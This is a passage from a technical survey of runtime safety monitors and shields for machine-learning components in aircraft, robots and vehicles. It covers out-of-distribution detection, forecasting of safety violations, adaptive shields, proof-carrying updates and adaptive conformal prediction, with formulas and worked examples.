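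Ferreira and colleagues deliberately made their test harder than those in which the monitors had first done well. They set every threshold using only ordinary data, whereas the confidence monitor's developers had used examples of unfamiliar data. The network was also small, with about 100,000 parameters. The benchmark is therefore good evidence against using those three monitors when the kinds of shift are unknown, but it does not show the best that learned monitors can do. In the landing experiment, a monitor based on recorded ranges rejected misread images at more than twice the rate of correctly read ones, at least on uncorrupted images.

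Another approach trains the monitor on the conditions in which the network fails. In *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024) add different combinations of haze and blur to traffic-sign images and measure the network's accuracy on each. In their example, the vehicle drives normally when accuracy is above 70 per cent, drives under a lower speed limit when it is 40 to 70 per cent, and stops or hands over to a person when it is below 40 per cent. They then train a second network to predict from an image which of these three ranges applies. Because this monitor predicts accuracy, a visible but harmless change to the image should not cause an alarm.

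This monitor classifies conditions rather than individual readings. If the network is 75 per cent accurate in light haze, all images with that haze get the label "normal", including the quarter that the network misreads. The labels also depend on the network that produced them, so Vardal and colleagues include a step to recreate the monitor whenever developers update the network.

### Forecasting a violation

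A single misread image may do no harm if the next one is correct, while a small error that persists for ten seconds can steer an aircraft off a taxiway. Sharifi, Stocco and Briand (2024), in *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting*, therefore forecast the safety property itself. They simulated a taxiing aircraft that steers with an open-source relative of Boeing's TaxiNet and must stay within 5 m of the centreline. At each moment, the safety measure is

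y = |distance from the centreline| − 5

A value of zero or more is a violation. The monitor forecasts y for each of the next three seconds from recent values of y, recent outputs of the steering network and facts about the run, such as the time of day and cloud cover. Each forecast is a range of possible values with their probabilities.

Suppose the aircraft is 3.8 m from the centreline, so y is −1.2. The middle forecasts for the next three seconds might be −0.9, −0.6 and −0.3, which would give no alarm. The cautious forecasts, which by the monitor's estimate y should exceed once in 200 times, might be −0.6, −0.1 and +0.4. A monitor that uses these raises an alarm while the aircraft is still 1.2 m inside the limit.

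Sharifi and colleagues compared four forecasting networks on data from 1,996 simulated runs. The most accurate was a temporal fusion transformer, which can combine fixed facts with measurements taken over time. They also tested it on a second property, that the aircraft's heading stays within 5 degrees of the centreline.

| Property | Forecast used for the alarm | Violations predicted | Alarms that were correct |
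|---|---|---|---|
| Within 5 m | Middle | 98.5% | 99.3% |
| Within 5 m | Cautious | nearly 100% | 92.4% |
| Within 5° | Middle | 61.8% | 80.4% |
| Within 5° | Cautious | 93.2% | 30.8% |

For the heading, the cautious forecast cut missed violations from 38 to 7 per cent, but more than two-thirds of its alarms were false. The centreline results look far better, partly because those violations were easier to predict. In many runs, the aircraft followed an imaginary line more than 5 m from the real one. Once the aircraft was there, the monitor only had to predict that it would stay there. The scores appear to include these cases, so they are a weaker measure of how often the monitor would have warned before the aircraft crossed the limit.

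The researchers chose three seconds because a person needs at least that long to take over a vehicle at 30 miles per hour. The transformer makes its forecast in about 2 milliseconds, which leaves nearly all of that time for a response. When the researchers extended the forecast to 12 seconds, accuracy generally fell. If a backup needed more than three seconds, the monitor would therefore miss more violations or raise more false alarms.

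The team also tried a simulated car that had to stay in its lane, with far less data. Using the cautious forecast, the transformer predicted 98.5 per cent of violations, and about 60 per cent of its alarms were correct.

### A Markov model with margins

A forecasting network gives no explanation for its forecast. In *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026) instead learn a model of how a situation develops, then calculate the risk from it. One of their examples is an aircraft approaching a runway while vehicles move on the ground.

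A hidden Markov model represents the situation as one of a fixed set of states, such as "vehicle waiting" or "vehicle on the runway", and gives the probability of moving from one state to another. The monitor receives only imperfect sensor readings, not the state itself. It uses the readings so far to estimate which states are likely, then calculates the chance of a collision within a set number of steps.

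With limited data, the probabilities themselves are uncertain, so Skurka and colleagues learn a range for each one. Suppose the range for a waiting vehicle to enter the runway in the next step is 0.10 to 0.50, and it carries the weight of 20 earlier observations. In 80 new observations, the vehicle enters 16 times. The new limits are

lower = (20 × 0.10 + 16) / (20 + 80) = 0.18

upper = (20 × 0.50 + 16) / (20 + 80) = 0.26

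If the new data had contradicted the old range, the method would have given the old range less weight.

The monitor always reports the highest risk that the ranges allow. If the vehicle has two chances to enter the runway before the aircraft lands, the highest risk is 1 − 0.74², or 0.45, and the lowest is 1 − 0.82², or 0.33. The gap between them shows where the model needs more data. Skurka and colleagues calculate this gap for a sample of sensor records, a step they call conformance testing. If the average gap is larger than a chosen limit, say 0.1, they run more simulations of the situations with the widest gaps, update the ranges and test again.

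In a benchmark with two robots, a model with single probabilities underestimated the risk for almost half of the sensor records, while the model with probability ranges almost never did. In another version of that benchmark, the targeted simulations produced an equally good monitor after exploring about two-thirds as many states. The targeted simulations made little difference in one of the airport benchmarks.

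Skurka and colleagues prove that the ranges converge on the true probabilities as the number of simulations grows without limit, if the model has the right states. With a finite number of simulations, a true probability can still lie outside its range, and the monitor may then underestimate the risk. The conformance test might not detect this, because it measures the model's own uncertainty. A model that leaves out an important variable can have narrow ranges around the wrong values. When the researchers withheld variables from a model of snakes and ladders, the monitor underestimated some risks.

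The method also becomes difficult to use on large models. On an airport benchmark with 10,760 states, every monitor tested gave results far from those of an ideal monitor, and the method did not finish within 12 hours on a version with 21,520 states. Such monitors are better suited to situations that engineers can describe with a few variables, like vehicle positions, than to raw camera images.

### Can one network vouch for another?

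If engineers cannot trust a network because nobody can verify it, a second network seems a poor monitor, because it would need a monitor of its own, and so on. Ferreira and colleagues point out that developers often build the monitor from the same training data as the network. If that data contains no runways in snow, neither component has learned what they look like. A monitor that uses the network's internal values depends on the network even more closely. The bound for two-channel systems does not help, since it requires a monitor that is probably perfect, and the landing monitors missed half of the errors.

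A learned monitor can be useful even if it isn't trustworthy on its own. Testers can run the monitor together with the network it checks and count the errors that get past both. In the landing experiment, the monitors reduced undetected errors from 20.2 to 10.5 per 100 images, and that count is valid even if nobody can explain either network. Testers don't need a third network because they can compare the outputs with the known positions of the runways. The monitor may also have an easier task than the network it checks, since recognising thick haze is simpler than finding a runway in it.

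This reply answers the objection in principle, but it justifies only as much confidence as the tests provide. Showing that any monitor misses fewer than one error in 1,000 takes thousands of tests without a miss, and testers must repeat them after developers retrain either network. Testing can therefore support a claim that a learned monitor removes a measured share of errors. To meet the failure rates that aviation requires, the system would also need protection that does not depend on the same images, such as a separate position source and a verified rule for abandoning the approach.

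### What to measure, and on which data

The test data must be independent of the data used to build either component. Dario and colleagues kept the runways in the training and test sets separate because images of the same runway are too similar. But they recorded the network monitor's ranges on images the network had trained on, where its internal values may be more regular than on new images. If so, the ranges are too narrow and cause extra false alarms. Sharifi and colleagues tested their forecasts on the last fifth of each run after training on the earlier part, so their figures do not measure how well the monitor would work on a new run.

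Missed hazards and false alarms should be reported at the threshold that the aircraft will use, and with hazards as rare as they are in service. Suppose a monitor catches 93 per cent of hazards and raises a false alarm in 5 per cent of safe situations. If one situation in ten is hazardous, as it might be in a test set, 67 per cent of its alarms are correct, but this falls to less than 2 per cent if one situation in 1,000 is hazardous.

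Designers also have to convert results for single images into results for whole landings. An aircraft flying at 70 metres per second takes about 79 seconds to cover the last 3 nautical miles. If the network monitor checked one image a second and wrongly rejected 8 per cent of correct readings, each independently, nearly every approach would include a false alarm. Real false alarms would probably cluster, because successive images are similar. The designers could require three alarms in a row before the aircraft abandons the landing, but the third alarm would come at least two seconds after the first. At 0.08 nautical miles, the closest distance that the conditions monitor accepts, the aircraft is only about two seconds from the runway.

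Finally, testers need to try distribution shifts that the monitor's designers did not anticipate, since a monitor that detects noise may miss blur. Dario and colleagues left out the landing dataset's real footage because the network had trained only on synthetic images, which means that every real landing would be a distribution shift for this network.

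## Monitors that rewrite their own rules during operation

The landing monitors did not change after training, so they would have treated real footage the same way on every approach. Some researchers instead let a monitor revise its own rule during operation. Lukina (2023) argues in *Combining Runtime Monitoring and Machine Learning with Human Feedback* that a monitor may fail to recognise anything beyond its specification, so it should be able to adapt when a failure leads people to change that specification.

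How much of the evidence for the old rule still applies after an update depends on which parts of the design an update cannot change and on what engineers have proved about the updates. When the surroundings change, the old rule stays in force until the system has gathered enough data to replace it.

### Labels from a person

*Into the Unknown* (Lukina, Schilling and Henzinger, 2020) presents a monitor for networks that sort images into classes, such as types of traffic sign. These networks can only choose among the classes in their training data, so they mislabel any new kind of object. One of the paper's examples is a household robot that encounters unfamiliar objects in a new home.

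Like the landing system's network monitor, this one uses the network's internal values, but it measures a distance instead of checking recorded ranges. For each class, the software groups the recorded values into clusters. It then measures how far a new image is from a cluster:

d = max over i of |cᵢ − pᵢ| / rᵢ

Here pᵢ is one of the image's internal values, cᵢ is the centre of the cluster for that value, and rᵢ is half the width of the box around the cluster. If a class has several clusters, the smallest distance counts. The threshold starts at 1, the edge of the box. The system then repeats these steps:

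1. The network labels an image, and the monitor calculates the distance from that class.
2. If the distance is within the threshold, the system accepts the label.
3. Otherwise, the monitor raises a warning and a person supplies the correct label.
4. If the network was right, the warning was a false alarm. When fewer than 90 per cent of warnings have been correct, the system recalculates the cluster centres and raises the threshold for that class.
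5. If the network was wrong, the system stores the image as an example of its true class. Once it has enough examples of a new class, it retrains a copy of the network to recognise that class and extends the monitor to cover it.

In step 4, the threshold moves part of the way towards the image that caused the false alarm:

new threshold = old threshold + (d − old threshold) × s* / s

where s* is the number of examples needed to learn a new class and s is the number already stored for this one. If s* is 300 and s is 6,000, a false alarm at a distance of 1.5 raises the threshold from 1 to 1.025.

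Lukina and colleagues tested the monitor on five image datasets. The networks were first trained on about half of the classes, and the others appeared during the test. In most tests, the person could label a number of images equal to 5 per cent of the training set. The table compares the monitor with one that uses recorded ranges and one that uses the network's confidence score. Neither adjusts its threshold after false alarms.

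| Images | Classes at start | Classes known at end, adaptive monitor | Correct warnings, adaptive monitor | Correct warnings, recorded ranges | Correct warnings, confidence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 5 of 10 | 10 | 81% | 60% | 71% |
| Clothing | 5 of 10 | 9 | 74% | 54% | 70% |
| Animals and vehicles | 5 of 10 | 10 | 75% | 61% | 53% |
| Traffic signs | 22 of 43 | 37 | 67% | 70% | 75% |
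| Handwritten letters and digits | 24 of 47 | 42 | 81% | 71% | 69% |

The adaptive monitor had the highest share of correct warnings in four of the five tests. But at first, about half of the images showed objects unfamiliar to the network, so even random warnings would have been right about half the time. If unfamiliar objects were rare, far more of the warnings would be false alarms. Lukina and colleagues leave this case to future work.

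The retrained networks were also less accurate than networks trained on every class from the start, scoring 54 per cent instead of 79 on animals and vehicles. Lukina and colleagues therefore use the retrained copy to help the monitor, not to replace the original network.

A more serious weakness is that Lukina and colleagues do not report how many wrong labels the monitor missed. During operation, the person sees only the images that trigger a warning, so missed errors are never counted. Raising the threshold can increase the share of warnings that are correct while letting more errors through. Lukina and colleagues say they prefer few false alarms, which makes sense when a person has limited time for labelling, but a safety monitor usually has to prioritize avoiding missed hazards.

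The distance formula and the target scores stay fixed, but nobody has proved that an update improves the monitor or even avoids making it worse. The method relies on a person who is always right and available in real time. It can also be slow to adapt, since for handwritten digits the system needs about 300 labelled examples of a new class before it retrains. Across the five tests, retraining the network took between 19 seconds and 6 minutes, and rebuilding the monitor took between 45 seconds and 41 minutes. Until both are done, any unfamiliar image that does not trigger a warning keeps its wrong label.

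### How tolerated near misses widen a limit

Relaxing a rule after each false alarm can gradually remove the protection the rule was meant to provide, though Lukina and colleagues do not report any such drift.

Suppose the factory cart's monitor only gives warnings during a trial period. Its threshold starts at the usual 10 m, which guarantees that the cart can stop 5 m from an obstacle. The controller usually turns the cart away in time. Whenever it does, a supervisor marks the warning as unnecessary, and the monitor moves its threshold a fifth of the way towards the reading that triggered the warning.

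The cart travels 2.5 m between readings, so the triggering reading is on average 1.25 m below the threshold. Each update therefore lowers the threshold by about 0.25 m. The last column shows where the cart would stop in the worst case if the monitor later took control of the brakes.

| Tolerated near misses | Threshold | Closest stop to an obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.00 m | 5.00 m |
| 1 | 9.75 m | 4.75 m |
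| 5 | 8.75 m | 3.75 m |
| 10 | 7.50 m | 2.50 m |
| 15 | 6.25 m | 1.25 m |

The first update breaks the guarantee, even though the change is small and the supervisor's judgement was correct. After 15 updates, the cart could stop just over a metre from a person. It may never have come within 5 m of anything in that time, so its record would look perfect.

The threshold is meant to leave the cart enough distance to stop when the controller fails to turn. The supervisor's judgements show that the controller usually turns in time, but not how much distance the cart needs to stop when the controller fails to turn. The threshold therefore drifts towards the distances at which the controller normally operates.

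A fixed minimum of 10 m would prevent this, but limiting the size of each update would not, since no single update was large. Engineers have no equivalent limit for the internal values of an image network, so they could instead keep a set of known errors and reject any update that makes the monitor miss more of them.

### Computing a shield

Engineers usually write a shield's safety rule in temporal logic and use a model of each action's possible outcomes to work out which actions to block. Classic shields allow an action only if the system can stay safe whatever happens next. This can be too restrictive when almost every action carries some risk, so probabilistic shields allow a small chance of failure.

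The model is usually a Markov decision process, which lists the possible states, the actions available in each, and the probability that an action leads to each next state. For a given number of steps h, the probability of staying safe after action a in state s is

P_h(s, a) = Σ T(s, a, s′) × P_{h−1}(s′)

T is the probability of moving to state s′, and P_{h−1}(s′) is the probability of staying safe for the remaining steps if the system always takes the safest action. This second probability is zero for unsafe states. The calculation starts from the last step and works backwards.

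For example, suppose a robot works on a loading platform. At the centre it can't fall, but driving fast takes it to the edge 20 per cent of the time. From the edge, it returns to the centre unless it falls, which happens 30 per cent of the time if it drives fast and 2 per cent if it drives slowly. With one step left, the best chance of staying safe is therefore 1 at the centre and 0.98 at the edge. With two steps left, the chances are

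centre, fast: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.98 = 0.996

edge, fast: 0.7 × 1 = 0.70

edge, slow: 0.98 × 1 = 0.98

If the rule requires at least a 95 per cent chance of staying safe, the shield lets the robot drive fast at the centre but not at the edge. The controller can choose any action the shield allows.

### Shields that learn the probabilities

The calculation needs probabilities that engineers often do not have. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) assumes that engineers know which states each action can lead to, but not how likely each one is. While the controller learns, the software counts the outcomes of the controller's actions, estimates the probabilities and recomputes the shield.

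In one version, the software calculates a range for each probability, much like the Markov monitors for the airport runway. It uses Hoeffding's inequality, which says that an observed frequency from n independent trials lies within

ε = √[ ln(2/δ) / (2n) ]

of the true probability, except with a probability of at most δ. With δ at one in 1,000, 100 trials give a margin of about 20 percentage points, and 10,000 trials reduce it to 2.

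A robust shield uses the worst value in each range, and an optimistic shield uses the best. In an example from Brorholt and colleagues, an action has a 10 to 30 per cent chance of leading to an unsafe state and the limit is 20 per cent, so the robust shield blocks the action and the optimistic one allows it. The robust shield is safer at first, but if it blocks too much, the controller may never collect the data that would narrow the range. The optimistic shield lets the controller collect this data, but at a higher risk.

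With this method, 15 near misses without an accident would barely change a robust shield. The margin would still be 50 percentage points, so the accident rate could be anywhere from 0 to 50 per cent. The cart's monitor, by contrast, moved its threshold in response to each near miss.

The safety guarantee has two other limits. If no action is safe enough, the shield allows the safest one and any others that are nearly as safe. The shield also ignores risks the system has already taken, even though 20 independent risks of 5 per cent each give a 64 per cent chance of at least one failure.

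Brorholt and colleagues assume that the environment does not change while the software learns about it. Suppose a robot has crossed a dry floor 900 times and slipped 9 times. The floor then becomes wet, and the robot slips on 20 of the next 100 crossings. The observed slip rate over all 1,000 crossings is 2.9 per cent, and adding the margin gives an upper limit of 9.1 per cent. A shield with a limit of 10 per cent would still allow the crossing, although the true risk is now about 20 per cent. Discarding older data would let the shield respond to the change sooner, but the margin would be wider because fewer crossings would remain.

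*Adaptive Shielding under Uncertainty* (Pranger, Bloem and colleagues, 2020) presents a shield designed for environments that change. It oversees the traffic lights at a junction, where traffic can increase suddenly, for example when an accident on a motorway sends many more cars through the city. The software continually updates its estimates of how many cars arrive from each direction and computes a new shield at fixed intervals. Each shield stays in use until the next one has been computed.

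This shield minimises a weighted sum of two penalties, one for poor traffic flow and one for overriding the controller, rather than enforcing a hard safety rule. Pranger and colleagues report that it kept traffic moving through the city in their simulated case. If the shield adapts a few minutes late, drivers wait longer, but the same delay would be unacceptable in a shield that prevents collisions.

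Another approach is to predict the consequences of actions from the current state at every step. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a shield that can adapt to a new obstacle without retraining the controller. Longer predictions generally led to better routes but took more computation at each step. A simpler shield that replaced every unsafe action with a stop left the system stuck indefinitely in one test but did better than the predictive shield in another.

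### One proof for a whole family of shields

In *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) do the difficult proof before operation. The proof contains adjustable limits on quantities that engineers do not know exactly, and it holds for any limits that those quantities actually fall within. During operation, the system only has to update the limits.

One of their examples is a train that must stop before a point e on the track. If the train is at position x with speed v, and its brakes slow it by at least b, it can still stop in time if

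x + v² / (2b) ≤ e

The shield allows the train to accelerate only if this condition will still hold at the next decision. Suppose engineers initially know only that b is at least 0.5 metres per second squared. With b set to 0.5, a train at 20 m/s needs 400 m to stop. The system then measures full braking 25 times and gets an average of 0.90, with a random error of 0.1 per measurement, so the average has an error of about 0.02. To leave a one in 1,000 chance of overestimating the brakes, the system subtracts about three times this error and sets b to 0.84. The stopping distance falls to 238 m, and the shield lets the train travel faster near the stopping point.

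This shield also becomes more permissive with experience, but that experience consists of brake measurements. A hundred accident-free journeys would not change b unless the train also measured its braking. Feng and colleagues require proof that each rule for updating a limit is statistically sound, and that a tighter limit can never turn a safe state into an unsafe one. The guarantee is probabilistic because unlucky measurements can still give a wrong limit.

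The train's braking performance must also stay the same, because the system in this example replaces a limit only when it finds a tighter one. If the rails became icy and the brakes could slow the train by only 0.6 m/s², b would stay at 0.84 even after new measurements. The train would then need 333 m to stop, about 95 m more than the shield assumed.

In a second version of the example, Feng and colleagues handle a quantity that varies: the unknown slope of the track. The engineers assume a maximum rate at which the slope's effect can change along the track, so a measurement becomes less informative as the train moves away from where it was taken. Suppose the slope adds at most 0.05 metres per second squared at one point, and its effect can change by at most 0.0001 per metre. A kilometre later, the limit has risen to 0.15, and the shield becomes more cautious until the train takes another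 measurement. Engineers could presumably treat gradual brake wear the same way, if they knew how fast the brakes could wear.

### Model updates that carry a proof

Engineers are sometimes unsure of a model's form as well as its parameter values. For example, they may not know whether an obstacle is stationary, moves in a straight line or moves in a circle. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) uses a set of possible models prepared in advance, each with a verified rule for safe actions.

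Fulton and Platzer create new models by modifying an existing one. A modification might add a random disturbance or turn a stationary obstacle into a moving one. They call a modification a verification-preserving model update if it produces a new model, including its control rule, and a proof that the rule keeps the modelled system safe. A theorem prover can then verify the result. Most of this work takes place before operation because it requires a lot of computation.

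During operation, the system follows a simple procedure:

1. Allow only actions that are safe according to every remaining model.
2. Carry out one of these actions and observe the result.
3. Remove any model that could not have produced this result.
4. Repeat with the remaining models.

For the factory cart, the three models might use braking decelerations of 2.5, 2.0 and 1.5 m/s², which give thresholds of 10.0, 10.3 and 10.8 m. At first, the cart must brake at 10.8 m to be safe under all three. If a braking test shows that the first model is correct, the system removes the other two and the threshold drops to 10.0 m. Fulton and Platzer also describe a version that chooses safe actions to rule out models.

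They prove that the system never reaches an unsafe state if one of the original models is accurate. The system never removes the accurate model, because that model always predicts what happens, and every permitted action is safe according to it. This is much stronger evidence than Lukina and colleagues have for their updates, but it requires the engineers to have thought of the right model in advance.

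The theorem also assumes that the same model stays accurate. Suppose the cart has removed the two models with weaker brakes, and the floor then becomes wet. At the next braking, the last model fails too. The published algorithm, read literally, would then allow every action, because it only requires an action to be safe according to every remaining model, and there are none. This assumption rules out that situation, but a real cart would need a separate rule for it, such as stopping.

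Fulton and Platzer partly address change by restoring the full set of models when the task changes. In one simulation, a car crosses an intersection and then has to avoid a pedestrian, and the system restores the models in between. This works when the system can recognise a new task has begun, which is easier than noticing a floor has become wet.

In another simulation, a car with adaptive cruise control follows a vehicle, but an unknown factor changes the effect of its acceleration commands. The method had no safety violations in 1,000 training episodes and avoided 204 more crashes than an earlier method. The unknown factor stayed constant within each episode and the models accounted for it, so the experiment did not test cases where the theorem's assumptions fail. The researchers also translated the monitoring conditions into Python by hand, and the proof does not cover that step.

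### Choosing among monitors verified in advance

Engineers have the tightest control if they verify several complete monitors in advance and let the system only choose between them. Sánchez and colleagues list this as one of three ways to reconfigure a hardware monitor during operation. The other two are changing values in its registers and reloading part of a programmable chip.

Each monitor stays as the engineers verified it, so its proof and test results remain valid for the conditions they cover. The new risk is choosing the wrong monitor. The F-15's crew could choose from a menu only because the failures were simulated.

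The system must also choose the right monitor in time. Suppose the factory cart has one monitor for dry floors, with a threshold of 10 m, and another for wet floors, with a threshold of 10.8 m. The dry-floor monitor lets the cart continue at a reading of 10.1 m, and the cart then drives onto a wet patch. Even if a sensor detects the water and the system switches to the wet-floor monitor one second later, the cart still stops at about 4.3 m, as it would without the second monitor. The system switched to the correct monitor too late, although both monitors met their specifications.

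Sánchez and colleagues describe such a selection as a change of operating mode, and note that the system has to remain stable during the change. Engineers would have to prove that whenever the system switches monitors, the cart is still in a recoverable state under the new one. This can take a lot of work, because with ten monitors there are 90 possible switches from one to another.

The cart could avoid the problem by starting with the wet-floor monitor and switching to the other one only after confirming that the floor ahead is dry. A switch to the less cautious monitor can wait, but the reverse switch is often urgent. This default doesn't work for every system, because the most restrictive monitor isn't always the safest. On the F-15, a tight limit could have disengaged the network just when a damaged aircraft needed the network's corrections.

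### Monitors written by foundation models

Writing monitors by hand takes a lot of work, and engineers may not anticipate every condition. Zheng and colleagues propose using foundation models, such as large language models, to draft the monitors. A model could read a written requirement, a test failure or an accident report and suggest a formal rule. They present this as part of a research agenda and do not report a trial of monitors produced this way.

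Zheng and colleagues recommend that engineers check the foundation model's output instead of trusting it. The model proposes a monitor, and an independent tool, such as a theorem prover, checks it against a formal specification. If the check fails, the tool returns an error or an example that violates the specification, and the model tries again. An unreliable model then does not make an accepted monitor unsafe, provided that the specification and the checking tool are correct.

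This works best when the formal specification already exists. If the model also writes the specification, it may produce a formula that is valid but does not mean what the engineers intended. Suppose the requirement is "When a person enters the aisle, the cart must stop within two seconds." A model might write

always (person enters → eventually the cart stops)

The formula leaves out the two-second limit. A theorem prover could confirm that a monitor implements the formula, and the cart could still take a minute to stop. The prover compares the monitor with the formula, so it cannot detect that the formula differs from the original sentence.

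Someone therefore has to compare the formula with the requirement. Zheng and colleagues recommend combining human review with consistency checks and test evidence. Reviewers could, for example, look at short recordings that the formula accepts, including one in which the cart stops after a minute. But if a model produced dozens of new formulas each week, reviewers would soon fall behind or start approving formulas without reading them properly.

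The same problem limits what a foundation model could safely change during operation. If the rule "always at least 5 m" stays fixed, the model could propose a new braking threshold for a wet floor, and a theorem prover could check that the threshold satisfies the rule for a given braking rate. This would be a proof-carrying update like those of Fulton and Platzer, but with a less predictable source of proposals. The braking rate would still have to come from measurements, because the theorem prover cannot establish how slippery the floor is. If the model could also change the 5 m rule, a person would need to approve the change, and until then the cart would have to keep using its old monitor or stop.

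## Monitors whose statistical thresholds move

A monitor can keep its rule fixed and let incoming data change only a threshold. The factory cart's threshold drifted to an unsafe value this way. Some statistical methods come with proofs about the errors they can make as data arrive, but these proofs cover less than a safety engineer might assume.

### A margin from past errors

Suppose the cart uses a network to predict where a walking person will be in one second. The prediction is never exact, so the cart must keep clear of a circle around the predicted position. Conformal prediction sets the radius of the circle from past errors. It works with any network because it uses only the errors.

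Engineers collect 99 cases that they did not use in training and measure the prediction error in each. They sort the errors and pick the 95th smallest, say 0.6 m. If the next case is of the same kind as the other 99, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The chance that it is among the 95 smallest is therefore 95 per cent, and so is the chance that the person will be inside the 0.6 m circle. (Statisticians call this chance "coverage". It is a different quantity from a monitor's coverage.)

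With n past cases and an accepted miss rate α, the radius is the kth smallest error, where

k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

Since k cannot be larger than n, 99 cases support a miss rate of 1 per cent at best. A miss rate of one in a million would take 999,999 cases.

The ranking argument requires the cases to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. Distribution shift breaks this condition. If a new crew walks faster and every error doubles, the 0.6 m circle contains only people whose error would have been below 0.3 m before, which might be 70 per cent of them instead of 95. A robot can also cause the shift. Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents*, give the example of a pedestrian who stops because a robot has come too close.

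Without exchangeability, no useful method can guarantee a miss rate for the next prediction. *Online Conformal Prediction with Efficiency Guarantees* (2025) explains that methods for data whose distribution changes therefore aim for the desired miss rate on average over time.

### Adjusting the level after every prediction

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, proposed the best-known method of this kind. It replaces the fixed α in the calculation of the radius with a level that changes after each prediction:

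new level = old level + γ × (target − latest error)

The latest error is 1 if the person was outside the circle and 0 otherwise. The step size γ sets how fast the level moves.

With a target of 0.05 and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers the level by 0.0095. If the level was 0.05, it falls to 0.0405, and the radius moves from the 95th percentile of recent errors to about the 96th. A correct prediction raises the level by 0.0005, so 19 correct predictions undo one miss, and the level stays steady when one prediction in 20 misses.

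Six misses in a row bring the level down to −0.007. At a negative level the method makes the circle infinitely large, so the next prediction cannot miss. The level then needs 14 steps to climb back to zero. This backstop keeps the level from ever falling below −γ, and a similar argument keeps it from rising above 1 + γ. Since the level adds up the differences between the target and the actual misses, those differences cannot grow without limit. After T steps,

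|average miss rate − target| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (Tγ)

where α₁ is the starting level. With target and starting level 0.05 and γ = 0.01, the average after 1,000 steps may still be off by 0.96/10 = 0.096. After 10,000 steps, it may be off by about 0.01. The proof needs no assumption about the data, so it holds even if the people in the aisle try to confuse the network.

The possible error of 0.096 is large relative to the target of 0.05, but nearly all of it is toward fewer misses than the target, which is harmless. Dixit and colleagues give a separate bound for each direction. Misses can exceed the target by at most (α₁ + γ)/γ, which is 6 here, so 1,000 predictions can contain at most 56 misses instead of 50.

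A larger γ makes the method respond faster to a shift but also makes the radius fluctuate more. Gibbs and Candès used 0.005 to test the method on forecasts of stock-market volatility, with a target miss rate of 10 per cent. They compared it with a fixed level, counting misses over windows of 500 trading days. The fixed level performed badly for some stocks, including Fannie Mae in the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive method stayed close to 10 per cent for all 12 stocks they examined. However, a window can meet the 10 per cent target even if all 50 misses fall on consecutive days.

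### How an average hides a cluster

The update rule can cause such clusters. Suppose the cart makes 1,000 predictions without a miss. The level rises from 0.05 to 0.55, and the radius shrinks to the 45th percentile of recent errors. If people then start to behave differently, the method can miss 58 times in a row before the level falls below zero. At ten predictions a second, the circle would be too small for nearly six seconds. The overall miss rate would be 58 in 1,058, or 5.5 per cent, which is within the bound.

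This is the worst case. In steady traffic, the shrinking circle would start to miss people long before the level reached 0.55, and each miss would enlarge the circle again. The level could climb that far only if the errors kept getting smaller, perhaps because the aisle was gradually emptying, but the proof does not rule this out. Even outside the worst case, misses are likely to cluster at dangerous moments, because people are harder to predict and more likely to be hit when they suddenly step sideways.

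*Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (2023) gives the extreme example of a method that ignores the data. For a target miss rate of 5 per cent over 10,000 steps, it would use the largest possible radius for the first 9,500 steps and a radius of zero for the last 500. Its average miss rate would be correct even though its predictions are useless. The paper therefore also requires a method's losses to stay close to those of the best fixed radius, which rules out this method. *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) makes the same criticism of the long-run rate and adds that comparisons of losses often have no direct connection with the usual goal of a correct miss rate at a given time.

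Another approach is to detect a shift and then recalibrate. According to *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (2026), some of these methods come close to the best achievable error rates, but they do not enforce a long-run rate on every possible sequence of data.

### A drone and a frisbee

Dixit and colleagues used the adaptive method to help a simulated drone avoid a thrown frisbee. Twenty times a second, the drone predicts the frisbee's path for the next ten steps, or half a second. The method sets a separate margin for each step, and a planner looks for a route that stays outside all ten. The drone must wait half a second to check a prediction made half a second ahead, so the margins for the later steps adapt with a delay.

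The researchers ran 1,000 simulations for each method at each of two accepted miss rates. They compared their margins with two others, one calculated by resampling past errors (the bootstrap) and one by a Kalman filter, which assumes errors follow a bell curve. Distances are presumably in metres.

| Accepted miss rate | Method | Planner found a route | Frisbee avoided when it did | Average closest distance |
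|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | Adaptive conformal | 83.8% | 99.2% | 2.91 |
| 2.5% | Bootstrap | 87.4% | 100% | 14.2 |
| 2.5% | Kalman filter | 97.1% | 100% | 5.27 |
| 5% | Adaptive conformal | 80.9% | 100% | 2.74 |
| 5% | Bootstrap | 90.3% | 100% | 4.97 |
| 5% | Kalman filter | 97.6% | 100% | 4.25 |

The adaptive margins let the drone pass closer to the frisbee. Dixit and colleagues count this as an advantage because the drone makes smaller detours. But the planner failed to find a route in 16 to 19 per cent of the simulations, far more often than with the Kalman filter. The researchers attribute this to sudden jumps in the margins when the step size is too large, and suggest adding a backup controller for these cases.

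Their safety theorem assumes that the planner always finds a route, so it does not apply to those simulations. Even when it applies, it covers only the average safety probability over all time steps. For a two-second throw (40 steps), with a step size of 0.01 and a target of 0.05, the theorem guarantees an average of at least 1 − 0.05 − 0.15 = 80 per cent. It does not explain why the simulated drone did much better than that.

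*Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling* (2025) describes a robot controller that takes the adaptive margins as an input and learns to use them. In simulated crowds like those used in training, it succeeded in 96.93 per cent of trials and had less than a third as many collisions as the best earlier methods. It also coped better when pedestrians changed speed, behaved differently or walked in groups, and the team ran it on a real robot. The results suggest that the margins are useful, but they measure the trained controller as a whole, and the long-run proof does not cover how often the robot will collide.

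### What a barrier certificate promises

A different method leaves the safety argument alone and tests whether the data still support it. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, apply it to systems with random disturbances. (They are a different team from the one whose four-legged robot learned to walk behind a backup controller.)

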